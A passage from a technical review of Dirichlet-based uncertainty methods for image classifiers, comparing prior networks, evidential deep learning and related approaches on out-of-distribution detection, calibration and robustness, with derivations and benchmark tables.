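Another group only partly reproduced the accuracy result. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, retrained both versions on CIFAR-10 and obtained 88.3% accuracy with the forward loss and 90.6% with the reverse loss, against 94.1% for a plain network. They trained the plain network with stochastic gradient descent but could not train either prior network that way, so they used the Adam optimiser instead. The change of optimiser may therefore explain part of the 3.5-point gap between the reverse-loss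 network and the plain one.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs with many classes

Nandy and colleagues argue that the reverse loss still gives ambiguous and OOD inputs similar Dirichlets. For a clear image, one class receives the whole target value $\beta$. For an ambiguous image, the overlapping classes share it, so each of their parameters is smaller and the Dirichlet is flatter. In their example, Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and Dir(34, 34, 34) both have a precision of 102, but their mutual information is 0.0008 and 0.0097 respectively.

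The comparison overstates the effect. At the exact minimum of the reverse loss, the wrong classes of a clear image have parameters of 1, not 0.01. The number of classes has a larger effect, as one can calculate from the targets with $\beta = 100$:

| Classes | Input | Target parameters | Precision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clear | 101 once, 1 nine times | 110 | 0.035 |
| 10 | Equally likely to be any class | 11 ten times | 110 | 0.040 |
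| 10 | OOD | 1 ten times | 10 | 0.374 |
| 100 | Clear | 101 once, 1 ninety-nine times | 200 | 0.209 |
| 100 | Equally likely to be any class | 2 a hundred times | 200 | 0.227 |
| 100 | OOD | 1 a hundred times | 100 | 0.418 |

With ten classes, the OOD target has about a tenth of the precision of the in-distribution targets. With a hundred classes, it has half their precision, so small errors in the network's output are enough to confuse in-distribution and OOD images. A larger $\beta$ would widen the gap, but Nandy and colleagues report that it also makes the network harder to train.

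Trained networks also give lower precision to images they misclassify, although the targets for ambiguous and clear images have the same precision. When Nandy and colleagues used low precision to detect errors on familiar images, the reverse-KL network had an AUROC of 88.7 on CIFAR-10, 73.1 on CIFAR-100 and 70.2 on TinyImageNet. If precision measured only unfamiliarity, and the errors came only from ambiguity, these values would be near 50. They may be higher because images that are hard to classify also resemble some of the OOD training images. Where they do, the reverse loss averages the in-distribution and OOD targets. For example, Dir(51, 51) and the flat Dir(1, 1) average to Dir(26, 26).

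### Moving the OOD target to the corners

The proposed remedy gives OOD inputs a Dirichlet with parameters below 1, so that its density lies at the corners of the simplex. The forward loss produced this same shape by accident for ambiguous inputs. Mutual information is much higher for this Dirichlet than for one with a central peak, so the two are easy to tell apart.

Setting the OOD targets in the reverse loss to 0.1 lowered a CIFAR-100 network's AUROC on TinyImageNet from 83.8 to 80.4. Nandy and colleagues found that the network often gave an OOD image some parameters above 1 and others below, which resembles the output for a familiar image.

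They therefore replaced the KL divergences with a loss that controls the mean and the precision separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\Big[-\ln p(y \mid x) - \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{in}}}{K}\sum_c \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_c)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ln p(c \mid x) - \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{out}}}{K}\sum_c \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_c)\Big].$$

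The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{in}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$, with $\gamma = 0.5$ in the image experiments. Each of the two losses combines cross-entropy with the precision regulariser. Cross-entropy favours the right label on familiar images and equal class probabilities on OOD ones. The concentration parameters are $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, so a logit of 5 gives 148, a logit of −5 gives 0.007, and raising the logits raises the precision. A positive $\lambda_{\mathrm{in}}$ raises the logits on familiar images, and a negative $\lambda_{\mathrm{out}}$ lowers them on OOD images.

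The sigmoid bounds the regulariser because its output stays between 0 and 1. A regulariser that used the precision itself could grow without bound and outweigh the cross-entropy, and in practice it made training fail numerically.

Nandy and colleagues tested two versions of their loss. A positive $\lambda_{\mathrm{out}}$ makes the Dirichlets for OOD inputs flatter than those for familiar inputs, and a negative one puts their density at the corners. They also compared outlier exposure, an ordinary softmax classifier trained to give equal class probabilities on the OOD images. All of these networks trained on the same OOD images: CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks, CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks, and 25,000 random ImageNet photographs for the TinyImageNet networks. STL-10 is another set of object photographs, and Textures contains pictures of surfaces. The scores are AUROC in percent,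 averaged over three runs. They are computed from the maximum class probability for the plain network and outlier exposure, and from mutual information for the rest.

| Trained on | OOD test set | Plain | Outlier exposure | Reverse KL | New loss, flat | New loss, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 75.9 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
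| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 90.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 68.8 | 89.5 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 69.6 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 72.5 | 92.2 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.9 | 91.3 | 82.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet | Textures | 70.9 | 95.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 98.7 |

The corner version had the highest score in every row, but the corners account for only part of the improvement. With 100 or 200 classes, the flat version of the new loss achieved most of that improvement. In a further test on CIFAR-100, setting $\lambda_{\mathrm{out}}$ to zero lowered the score by less than a percentage point on each of the three OOD sets. The corners mattered more on CIFAR-10, where the flat version was no better than the reverse loss.

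Outlier exposure, which also trains on OOD images but does not require a Dirichlet, provides a baseline missing from the 2018 image experiments. It scored within a point of the reverse-KL network on CIFAR-10 and beat it in all five comparisons with more classes. Most of these prior networks' advantage over plain classifiers therefore came from training on OOD images.

The calibration results were similar. Nandy and colleagues measured root-mean-square calibration error on test sets that were half OOD, counting every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. For TinyImageNet, the error was 5.2 for the plain network, 5.3 for MC dropout, 7.2 for reverse KL, 4.2 for outlier exposure and 2.7 for the corner version. The reverse-KL network also had a higher error than the plain one on CIFAR-100 (10.4 versus 6.6).

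The corner version needs a different uncertainty measure because it gives OOD inputs low differential entropy. Differential entropy had an AUROC of 6.0 as an ordinary uncertainty score for the CIFAR-10 network on TinyImageNet. *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2021), which applies the corner target to eye-disease screening, uses mutual information.

### Transfer to other kinds of OOD data

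The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) lists the 2018 loss and the loss of Nandy and colleagues among those that require OOD training data. Such a loss constrains the network only at the inputs in its two datasets, so the network need not output a flat Dirichlet elsewhere. Far along a ray in a ReLU network's input space, each logit has the form $r s_c + a_c$, so the precision is $\sum_c e^{r s_c + a_c}$. If any slope $s_c$ is positive, the precision grows exponentially with the distance $r$. This limit shows that training on OOD examples near the data doesn't guarantee uncertainty farther away, although, as with softmax confidence, it doesn't apply directly to photographs.

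One defence of the method is that training the network on a broad set of OOD examples, or a set that closely surrounds the training data, may be enough without covering every kind of OOD input. Malinin recommends OOD examples close to the training data, so that the network learns a tight boundary around it.

The early MNIST results support this. Malinin and Gales generated their OOD examples with factor analysis, a simple statistical model of the digit images, and increased its variance to push the samples towards the edge of the data. The network was trained without real OOD images, but its differential entropy had an AUROC of 99.7 on Semeion, another set of handwritten digits, compared with 92.9 for the plain network's predictive entropy. The AUROC for differential entropy was 100.0 on street digits and everyday objects.

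In 2019, Malinin and Gales also found transfer to stronger adversarial attacks. They replaced the OOD training set with images altered by the one-step FGSM attack, and trained the network to predict the right class on them with a wide Dirichlet. They then tested it with an iterative attack designed to change the prediction without changing the uncertainty. They set the detection threshold so that the proportion of attacks that succeeded at both equalled the proportion of natural images wrongly flagged. After 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, this proportion was 0.25 for the prior network, compared with the maximum of 0.5 for plain, adversarially trained and dropout networks. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller. However, both attacks follow the network's gradient, so the test attack was a stronger version of the kind used in training.

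CIFAR-100 is a harder test, because three studies trained prior networks on it with different OOD examples. Malinin and Gales (2019) used TinyImageNet, Mitros and colleagues used SVHN, and Nandy and colleagues used CIFAR-10. The table leaves out the OOD sets each network trained on. The reference is the ensemble in the 2019 study and a plain network in the other two. The scores for Nandy and colleagues are for their reverse-KL network.

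| OOD training set | OOD test set | Reference | Prior network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 85.6 | 100.0 | +14.4 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 78.9 | 84.8 | +5.9 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 57.8 | −18.7 |
| SVHN | LSUN bedrooms | 77.2 | 86.4 | +9.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 85.2 | +6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 68.8 | 83.8 | +15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 69.6 | 89.3 | +19.7 |
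| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 72.5 | 89.3 | +16.8 |

Seven of the eight differences are positive, so OOD training appears to transfer often. Some of this transfer is between similar datasets. The network trained with CIFAR-10 as its OOD set improved most on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

The score of 57.8 is a severe failure, since it is close to chance and the ensemble reached 76.5 without seeing any OOD images. TinyImageNet is broader than SVHN, with 200 classes, and closer to CIFAR-100, because it consists of object photographs. Neither property would have predicted the result, since the network that trained on house numbers did much better on CIFAR-10. The three studies differ in architecture, training and uncertainty measure, so the OOD set may not explain the whole difference. But the scores of 100.0 and 57.8 come from the same kind of network in the same study,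 and they show how much transfer can vary between test sets.

Image processing may be part of the reason. The original TinyImageNet and LSUN images are larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so the researchers shrank them, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images already come at that size. A network could learn to output flat Dirichlets in response to traces of shrinking instead of unfamiliar objects. It would then detect LSUN perfectly and miss CIFAR-10. The researchers did not test this explanation.

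Nandy and colleagues also swapped the familiar and OOD datasets. They trained a simple two-class detector to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, first with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and then with CIFAR-100. On Textures, the detector's AUROC was 99.7 in the first case and 65.4 in the second, while that of their own prior network fell from 99.7 to 85.2. Both drops could occur because a narrow OOD set of ten classes transfers poorly, but the swap also broadens the familiar set, which could have the same effect.

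A cleaner experiment would change only the OOD training examples. *Posterior Network* (2020), which proposes a method that needs no OOD data, makes this comparison on MNIST with two reverse-KL prior networks, one trained with uniform noise as its OOD data and the other with FashionMNIST. The paper treats training on the OOD test data as unfair, but FashionMNIST is also one of its two OOD test sets. Only the other set, K-MNIST, tests the second network on OOD data unlike what it was trained on.

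Malinin and Gales attribute the CIFAR-10 failure to the classifier and the OOD training data, not to the reverse loss, and expect a more appropriate OOD set to help. That is plausible, but they could tell the set was inappropriate only after testing on CIFAR-10. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) argues more generally that suitable OOD data is often unavailable, and that training on one kind cannot guarantee robustness to the countless other kinds.

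## Whether a Dirichlet output can measure ignorance

A prior network learns when to be uncertain from OOD examples that its designers choose. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed in 2018, also outputs a Dirichlet but trains only on ordinary labelled data, so if it worked as intended, it would remove the need to choose OOD examples. Since 2022, several papers have argued that the precision of this Dirichlet doesn't measure how much the network has learned about an input. Their arguments mostly concern the training loss, and parts of them also apply to prior networks.

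### Evidential deep learning

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) traces the method to subjective logic, a formalism for opinions that can be partly uncommitted. For each class, the network computes a non-negative amount of evidence and adds 1. With no evidence for any of three classes it outputs the flat Dir(1, 1, 1), and with ten units for the first class it outputs Dir(11, 1, 1). Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, write its loss for an input $x$ as

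$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha(x))}\big[\lVert \mu - y \rVert^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid 1, \dots, 1)\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The expected squared error rewards accurate class probabilities, and the penalty, with weight $\lambda$, pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet.

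Like a prior network, an evidential network uses one pass per input and represents ignorance with a flat Dirichlet. But its loss has no OOD term, so it gives flat outputs on unfamiliar inputs only if its training happens to generalise that way.

*probly* (2026) puts evidential and prior networks in one family and describes the concentration parameters as the strength of evidence. This reading comes from Bayesian statistics, where updating a flat Dirichlet prior on $n_c$ observations of each class $c$ gives a posterior with parameters $1 + n_c$. The precision, which is the sum of these parameters, therefore increases by one with each observation. The dispute is over whether a trained network's parameters behave like these counts.

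### Averaging the loss over the Dirichlet

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) study the simplest case, in which a single input occurs repeatedly, like tosses of one coin. They require a loss whose minimisation reduces the expected uncertainty as observations accumulate and, with unlimited data, shrinks the predicted distribution to a point at the true probability.

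Take the loss without its penalty first. Let $Q$ be any distribution over probability vectors $\mu$, and let $\ell(\mu, y)$ be an ordinary loss, such as squared error or the negative log probability of the label. Over $N$ observations, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim Q}\,\ell(\mu, y_n) = \int g(\mu)\,Q(d\mu), \qquad g(\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(\mu, y_n).$$

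This is the average of $g$ under $Q$, so it can't be lower than the smallest value of $g$, and $Q$ reaches that minimum by putting all its probability on the $\mu$ where $g$ is smallest. For both losses just mentioned, this $\mu$ is the observed frequency of each class. After one toss that lands heads, the best $Q$ puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads. After seven heads in ten tosses, it puts all its probability on a 0.7 chance of heads, as it would after 70,000 heads in 100,000.

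For a Dirichlet, one can see the pressure towards certainty in the squared error itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \mu - y \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar\mu - y \rVert^2 + \sum_c \frac{\bar\mu_c(1-\bar\mu_c)}{\alpha_0 + 1},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean. For a coin that lands heads half the time, the loss is 0.667 for Dir(1, 1), 0.505 for Dir(51, 51), and approaches 0.5 as the precision grows. No finite precision is optimal, so the precision of a trained network depends on when training stops.

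### Losses that use only the mean

Other methods compute the loss on the average prediction, as $\ell(\mathbb{E}_Q\,\mu, y)$. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that this loss doesn't determine a unique Dirichlet. The mean is $\alpha/\alpha_0$, so multiplying every parameter by the same number doesn't change the loss. Dir(1, 1) and Dir(51, 51) fit any set of labels equally well, and the random initialisation and the optimiser determine which one the network outputs.

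The underlying problem is that a single label per input carries no information about the spread of $Q$. If one draws a probability from $Q$ and then tosses a coin that lands heads with that probability, the overall chance of heads is the mean of $Q$, whatever its spread. Estimating the spread would require a sample of probability vectors, but as Bengs and colleagues point out, each input has only one true vector, and nobody observes it.

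### What the penalty does

The penalty prevents certainty, but it also fixes the level of uncertainty. The calculation is exact for the log loss. If $\eta$ is the vector of true label probabilities at an input, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[-\sum_c \eta_c \ln\mu_c\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big] = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1 + \eta/\lambda)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

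The two sides agree because the flat density is constant and $\sum_c(\eta_c/\lambda)\ln\mu_c$ is, up to another constant, the logarithm of the density of $\mathrm{Dir}(1+\eta/\lambda)$. The best output is this Dirichlet. Its precision is $K + 1/\lambda$, and the number of observations doesn't appear in that formula. Shen and colleagues prove a more general version of this result that also covers other kinds of prediction.

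The next table compares the Bayesian posterior with the minimum of the penalised loss at $\lambda = 0.01$ for a coin that has landed heads in half of its tosses.

| Tosses | Bayesian posterior | Standard deviation | Penalised loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(6, 6) | 0.139 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 |
| 100 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | Dir(501, 501) | 0.016 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 |
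| 100,000 | Dir(50001, 50001) | 0.0016 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 |

The two agree only at 100 tosses, where $N = 1/\lambda$. The penalised loss is overconfident with less data and underconfident with more.

The mismatch arises because the loss applies the penalty to every observation, whereas a Bayesian prior counts once for the whole dataset. With a single penalty and $\lambda = 1$, minimising the total log loss would give the Bayesian posterior exactly. This fix is easy to apply to a coin but hard to apply to photographs, because they rarely repeat. One would have to decide how many training images count as observations of a given new image, and the loss does not specify this number. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering $\lambda$ as the dataset grows, but object that someone outside the learner would still control its uncertainty.

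Their simulation is poor evidence for their conclusion that uncertainty doesn't decrease with sample size. For a fair coin, squared error and $\lambda = 0.1$, the average entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.38 bits with 10 tosses to 1.58 with 100,000, where a uniform distribution has 9.97. For $\lambda$ of 0.1 or more, the average entropy depends almost entirely on $N/\lambda$. For example, it was 8.19 bits both for 100 tosses with $\lambda = 1$ and for 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$. Counting the penalty once for the whole dataset gives the same value, so the simulation apparently minimised a different loss from the one in the theorems.

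Two of their three theorems also have faulty proofs. Shen and colleagues noticed that the proofs give a point mass a differential entropy of 0 instead of minus infinity. With the correct value, the penalty for complete certainty is infinite for any positive $\lambda$, so the theorem that a small $\lambda$ leads to complete certainty is false. The other theorem's conclusion, that uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data, still holds for every positive $\lambda$ because $K + 1/\lambda$ is finite. The result for losses without a penalty is unaffected.

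The penalty also distorts data uncertainty, which people usually measure as the average entropy of $\mu$ under the Dirichlet. A coin that always lands heads has no data uncertainty, but at the minimum of the penalised log loss this average is 0.50 nats for $\lambda = 1$, 0.051 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.001 for $\lambda = 0.0001$.

### Which steps apply to prior networks

On familiar images, the penalised log loss has the same minimum as Malinin and Gales's reverse KL loss when $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The table gives the precision that minimises each loss on a familiar input, assuming the network can output any Dirichlet.

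| Loss | Best precision |
|---|---|
| Averaged over the Dirichlet, no penalty | Infinite |
| Mean only | Undetermined |
| Averaged log loss with penalty | $K + 1/\lambda$ |
| Prior network, reverse KL | $K + \beta$ |
| Prior network, forward KL | Finite, set by the targets and the mix of labels |
| Prior network, loss of Nandy and colleagues | Infinite |

The argument that a point mass is optimal doesn't apply to either KL loss, because both have targets with finite precision. The forward loss also isn't linear in the network's Dirichlet, since it averages over the target rather than over the network's Dirichlet. But for both losses, the best precision doesn't depend on the number of training images, so the argument about fixed targets applies fully.

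The argument about the mean applies to the cross-entropy term in Nandy and colleagues' loss and to the one Malinin and Gales added in 2018. Neither term affects the precision. In Nandy and colleagues' loss, only the sigmoid regulariser affects it. On familiar images, this regulariser keeps lowering the loss as the logits grow, so the precision the network reaches depends on how training limits that growth.

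Prior networks also have an OOD term, and for the reverse loss one can work out its effect exactly. Let $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the two training sets at an input, and $\gamma$ the weight of the OOD term. The reverse loss averages the parameters of its targets, so the best output is

$$\mathrm{Dir}\big(1 + \beta\,w(x)\,\eta(x)\big), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + \gamma\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)} .$$

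The precision is $K + \beta\,w(x)$. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal numbers of images from each set, $w(x)$ is the probability that the input came from the training set rather than the OOD set. An ideally trained prior network thus contains a two-class detector and multiplies the detector's output by a constant its designers chose.

The proofs weaken Malinin and Gales's method less than they weaken the reading of the precision as a count of evidence. Malinin and Gales's network is meant to capture distributional uncertainty, not model uncertainty, and a network that separates two datasets correctly need not change its output when both double in size. However, the proofs do rule out using the precision to find parts of the training distribution with few examples.

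### Comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues proposed a reference against which to test the distributions that evidential methods predict. To build it, they draw many new training sets of the same size, train an ordinary network on each, and collect the networks' predictions at an input. The spread of these predictions shows how much the answer depends on the particular training set.

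Their classification problem had two classes and one input, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The true probability of class 1 was $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 over these inputs. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on 100, 500 or 1,000 points, and built the reference from 100 resampled training sets. The evidential networks had the same architecture apart from a second output. They trained these with either an averaged or a mean-only loss, with and without an entropy penalty.

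| Loss | Result |
|---|---|
| Averaged, no penalty | Very narrow intervals, close to a point mass |
| Averaged, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Wider intervals, but far from the reference, especially outside the training range |
| Mean only, no penalty | Wider intervals in the run shown, but very different ones in other runs |

They also measured the distance between the predicted and reference distributions at 100 points from 0 to 1, for six values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5. The distance was relatively large both inside and outside the training range, and changing $\lambda$ by orders of magnitude made no clear difference. They then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points from different random starts. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as the theory predicts. With the mean-only loss, the parameters varied widely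 between runs, and adding a penalty reduced the variation.

The paper also proves a theorem about penalised losses, but the theorem shows only that the predicted distribution differs from the reference for some $\lambda$ and some input. It would still hold if one well-chosen $\lambda$ made the two distributions match at every input. The experiments are better evidence, although they use a very small problem and none of the networks was trained with an OOD term.

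Matching the reference also wouldn't guarantee high uncertainty on OOD inputs. The reference consists of separately trained networks, and in the 2025 comparison by Grefsrud and colleagues, such networks mostly agreed far from the data, with probabilities near 1. Jürgens and colleagues don't regard their reference as the true uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

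### Detection without a meaningful precision

Shen and colleagues trained four Dirichlet methods, including prior networks with the reverse loss, on increasingly large samples of real data and measured mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy rose with sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant for all four methods, as the proofs predict for familiar inputs.

The same paper tested how well the methods detect OOD images. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, scored by mutual information and averaged over five runs. Belief Matching minimises the penalised log loss from the calculation above. Posterior Networks derive their precision from an estimate of the data's density. The two distillation methods train many ordinary networks, then train one more to output a Dirichlet that matches their predictions.

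| Method | SVHN | FashionMNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, reverse KL | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Evidential deep learning | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

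Belief Matching shows that a method can detect OOD inputs well without representing uncertainty faithfully. The precision that minimizes its loss is the same however much data the network has seen. It never trained on OOD images, yet it detected them about as well as bootstrap distillation, the only method whose uncertainty Shen and colleagues found to fall steadily towards zero as the dataset grew. On CIFAR-100, the distillation methods had a clearer lead.

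Shen and colleagues proposed bootstrap distillation. They trained 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training data, which gave the final network a sample of 100 probability vectors for each image. Single labels don't provide that information. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argued that virtually no loss can reward a truthful second-order distribution. According to Shen and colleagues, that argument covers only losses that compare the distribution with labels, so it doesn't apply to distillation, though distillation requires training all 100 networks.

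Three further experiments suggest that the Dirichlet networks work as detectors rather than as measures of knowledge:

- Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved detection on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, this raises the best precision under the log loss from 20 to 10,010. A tenfold change in $\lambda$ has no interpretation as a change in evidence, because the data stay the same.
- Replacing the reverse KL loss with a plain squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and of the target parameters gave comparable detection. The probabilistic derivation of the loss therefore seems to contribute little.
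- Removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics from each training batch, improved the prior network's detection in both VGG-16 and a residual network.

The batch normalisation result may partly explain why prior networks did well for Malinin and Gales but badly in several reproductions, including this one, though the networks in those studies also differed in other ways. A plausible mechanism is that familiar and OOD images have different activation statistics, so batches that contain OOD images are normalised differently from the batches the network receives later. Shen and colleagues also saw the prior network's loss fluctuate strongly during training, which they attribute to conflict between the loss's two terms.

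They compare the whole family with an existing detector from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). That method takes an ordinary classifier and computes the energy of an input,

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_c e^{z_c},$$

then trains the network to have low energy on familiar images and high energy on OOD ones. In a prior network $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, so the energy is $-\ln\alpha_0$ and the two methods rank inputs identically by precision and by energy. Since the energy detector does not claim to separate kinds of uncertainty, a good detection score can't support that claim for prior networks either. The detection results for Dirichlet networks also include no ordinary softmax classifier, so they don't show how much the Dirichlet adds.

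### Slightly altered images

A useful detector should also keep its ranking when an image changes too little to matter to a person. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this for a prior network, an evidential network, a Posterior Network and ensemble distillation. They trained all four on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the prior network's OOD set, and altered test images to change either the predicted class or the uncertainty.

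For the uncertainty test, they altered SVHN images to seem familiar and left the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. The radius is the overall size of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 0.01. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, in percent, with differential entropy as the uncertainty measure.

| Model | Unaltered | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 |
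|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 54.4 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| Evidential network | 80.3 | 58.2 | 34.6 |
| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Ensemble distillation | 82.8 | 72.0 | 20.8 |

With larger changes, the scores for the prior network and ensemble distillation both fell to 15.4, apparently the lowest value this measure can take here. At that value, nearly every familiar image has a higher uncertainty score than the OOD images. Altering the familiar images instead had a similar effect.

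When the alterations aimed only to change the predicted class, uncertainty didn't reveal them reliably. The test used equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, so random guessing would score 50. The prior network scored between 53 and 56 for the three smallest radii and 35 for the largest, where altered images tended to have lower uncertainty than the originals. The best score of any model on CIFAR-10 was 66.9, for the Posterior Network at a radius of 0.2. On tabular sensor data, the Posterior Network reached 99.0 for the largest changes. Kopetzki and colleagues attribute this to density estimation working better on such data.

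They also tested whether low uncertainty still indicated a correct prediction. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images it did, with scores from 92.9 for the prior network to 98.7 for the Posterior Network. On images altered at a radius of 0.5, these two scores fell to 37.6 and 7.8. These figures exaggerate how much the uncertainty deteriorated, because the score also depends on the share of correct predictions, which collapsed under these alterations. A model with almost no correct predictions would score close to zero even if its uncertainty still ranked its predictions fairly well.

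Robust training, which adds altered or noisy images to the training data, made the predicted classes more stable but did not solve the uncertainty problem. Kopetzki and colleagues chose an uncertainty threshold for each model and measured the percentage of images that were on the correct side of it and guaranteed to stay there under small changes. The table gives these percentages for two of the models, at the lowest noise level used for the guarantee.

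| Training data | Prior network, familiar | Prior network, OOD | Evidential, familiar | Evidential, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2 | 3.7 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| With random noise | 1.5 | 97.5 | 58.9 | 92.9 |
| With images altered to change the class | 99.8 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 96.6 |
| With images altered to change the uncertainty | 1.1 | 99.2 | 38.6 | 77.9 |

For the prior network, the two shares total between 87 and 100 in every row. A rule that ignored the image and guessed would also total 100, so robust training changed only which answer the network gave for nearly every image. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that the models can be robust on familiar data or on OOD data but hardly on both. Random noise was a partial exception because it raised both shares for the evidential network.

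Malinin and Gales reported much better results on altered images in 2019, but their prior network had trained on altered images as its OOD set. Training on CIFAR-100 alone apparently doesn't teach a prior network to recognise such alterations. Malinin and Gales also counted an alteration as successful only if it both changed the predicted class and escaped detection, while Kopetzki and colleagues tested class predictions and uncertainty separately. They think a model should classify a slightly altered image correctly rather than flag it.

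### Usefulness as a ranking

Defenders of evidential methods can accept the proofs and still use the outputs. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the approach to clicks on search results, acknowledges that its training doesn't converge on an appropriate distribution. It cites the view that evidential deep learning is a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, and it uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the model from becoming certain. Jürgens and colleagues also allow for this, saying that OOD detection needs only relative uncertainty, which probably explains why the methods do well at it.

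The defence is sound for ranking, and Belief Matching's scores support it. But if early stopping sets the precision, training the same network on the same data for longer makes it more certain. A precision of 100 doesn't mean that the network has seen the equivalent of 100 examples, and it isn't comparable with the precision of a network that has a different $\lambda$ or $\beta$. An active learner also can't rely on the precision to fall in regions it has already sampled. The split between data uncertainty and other kinds also depends on the penalty.

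Even the ranking needs testing in each application, because Grefsrud and colleagues' evidential networks were mostly certain on inputs far outside the training data. A prior network's OOD term makes a good ranking more likely near the OOD examples chosen for training. But if the precision is used only to rank inputs, the method should be compared with simpler detectors such as outlier exposure, which matched or beat the reverse-KL network in most of Nandy and colleagues' comparisons.

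*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) tries to give Dirichlet outputs a firmer basis by replacing probability with possibility theory, in which the most plausible candidate has degree 1 and the degrees need not add up to 1. It derives a closed-form loss and reports competitive results on several benchmarks. The loss includes a penalty on the parameters of the wrong classes, whose weight the designers choose, so the model's uncertainty may still depend partly on that weight rather than on the data.

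## Remedies and their test results

Dropout's passes agree too often because they share one set of weights, and a prior network's uncertainty depends on the OOD examples in its training data. Other methods address these causes, and many still need only one trained network. All of these methods have failures, some of which also affect dropout.

### More varied samples

A deep ensemble replaces dropout masks with separate training runs, each with its own random starting weights and its own order of the data.

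Separately trained networks disagree more than dropout masks of a single network because each training run can learn different features. Suppose every cat in a training set is orange and every dog is grey. A network can separate them by colour or by shape, and both fit the labels equally well. One run may learn colour and another shape, and these two networks will disagree about a grey cat. A dropout mask on the colour network removes some of the units that detect colour, but the rest still detect it. Dropout training also makes predictions under different masks more similar, because the same weights have to predict the training labels under every mask.

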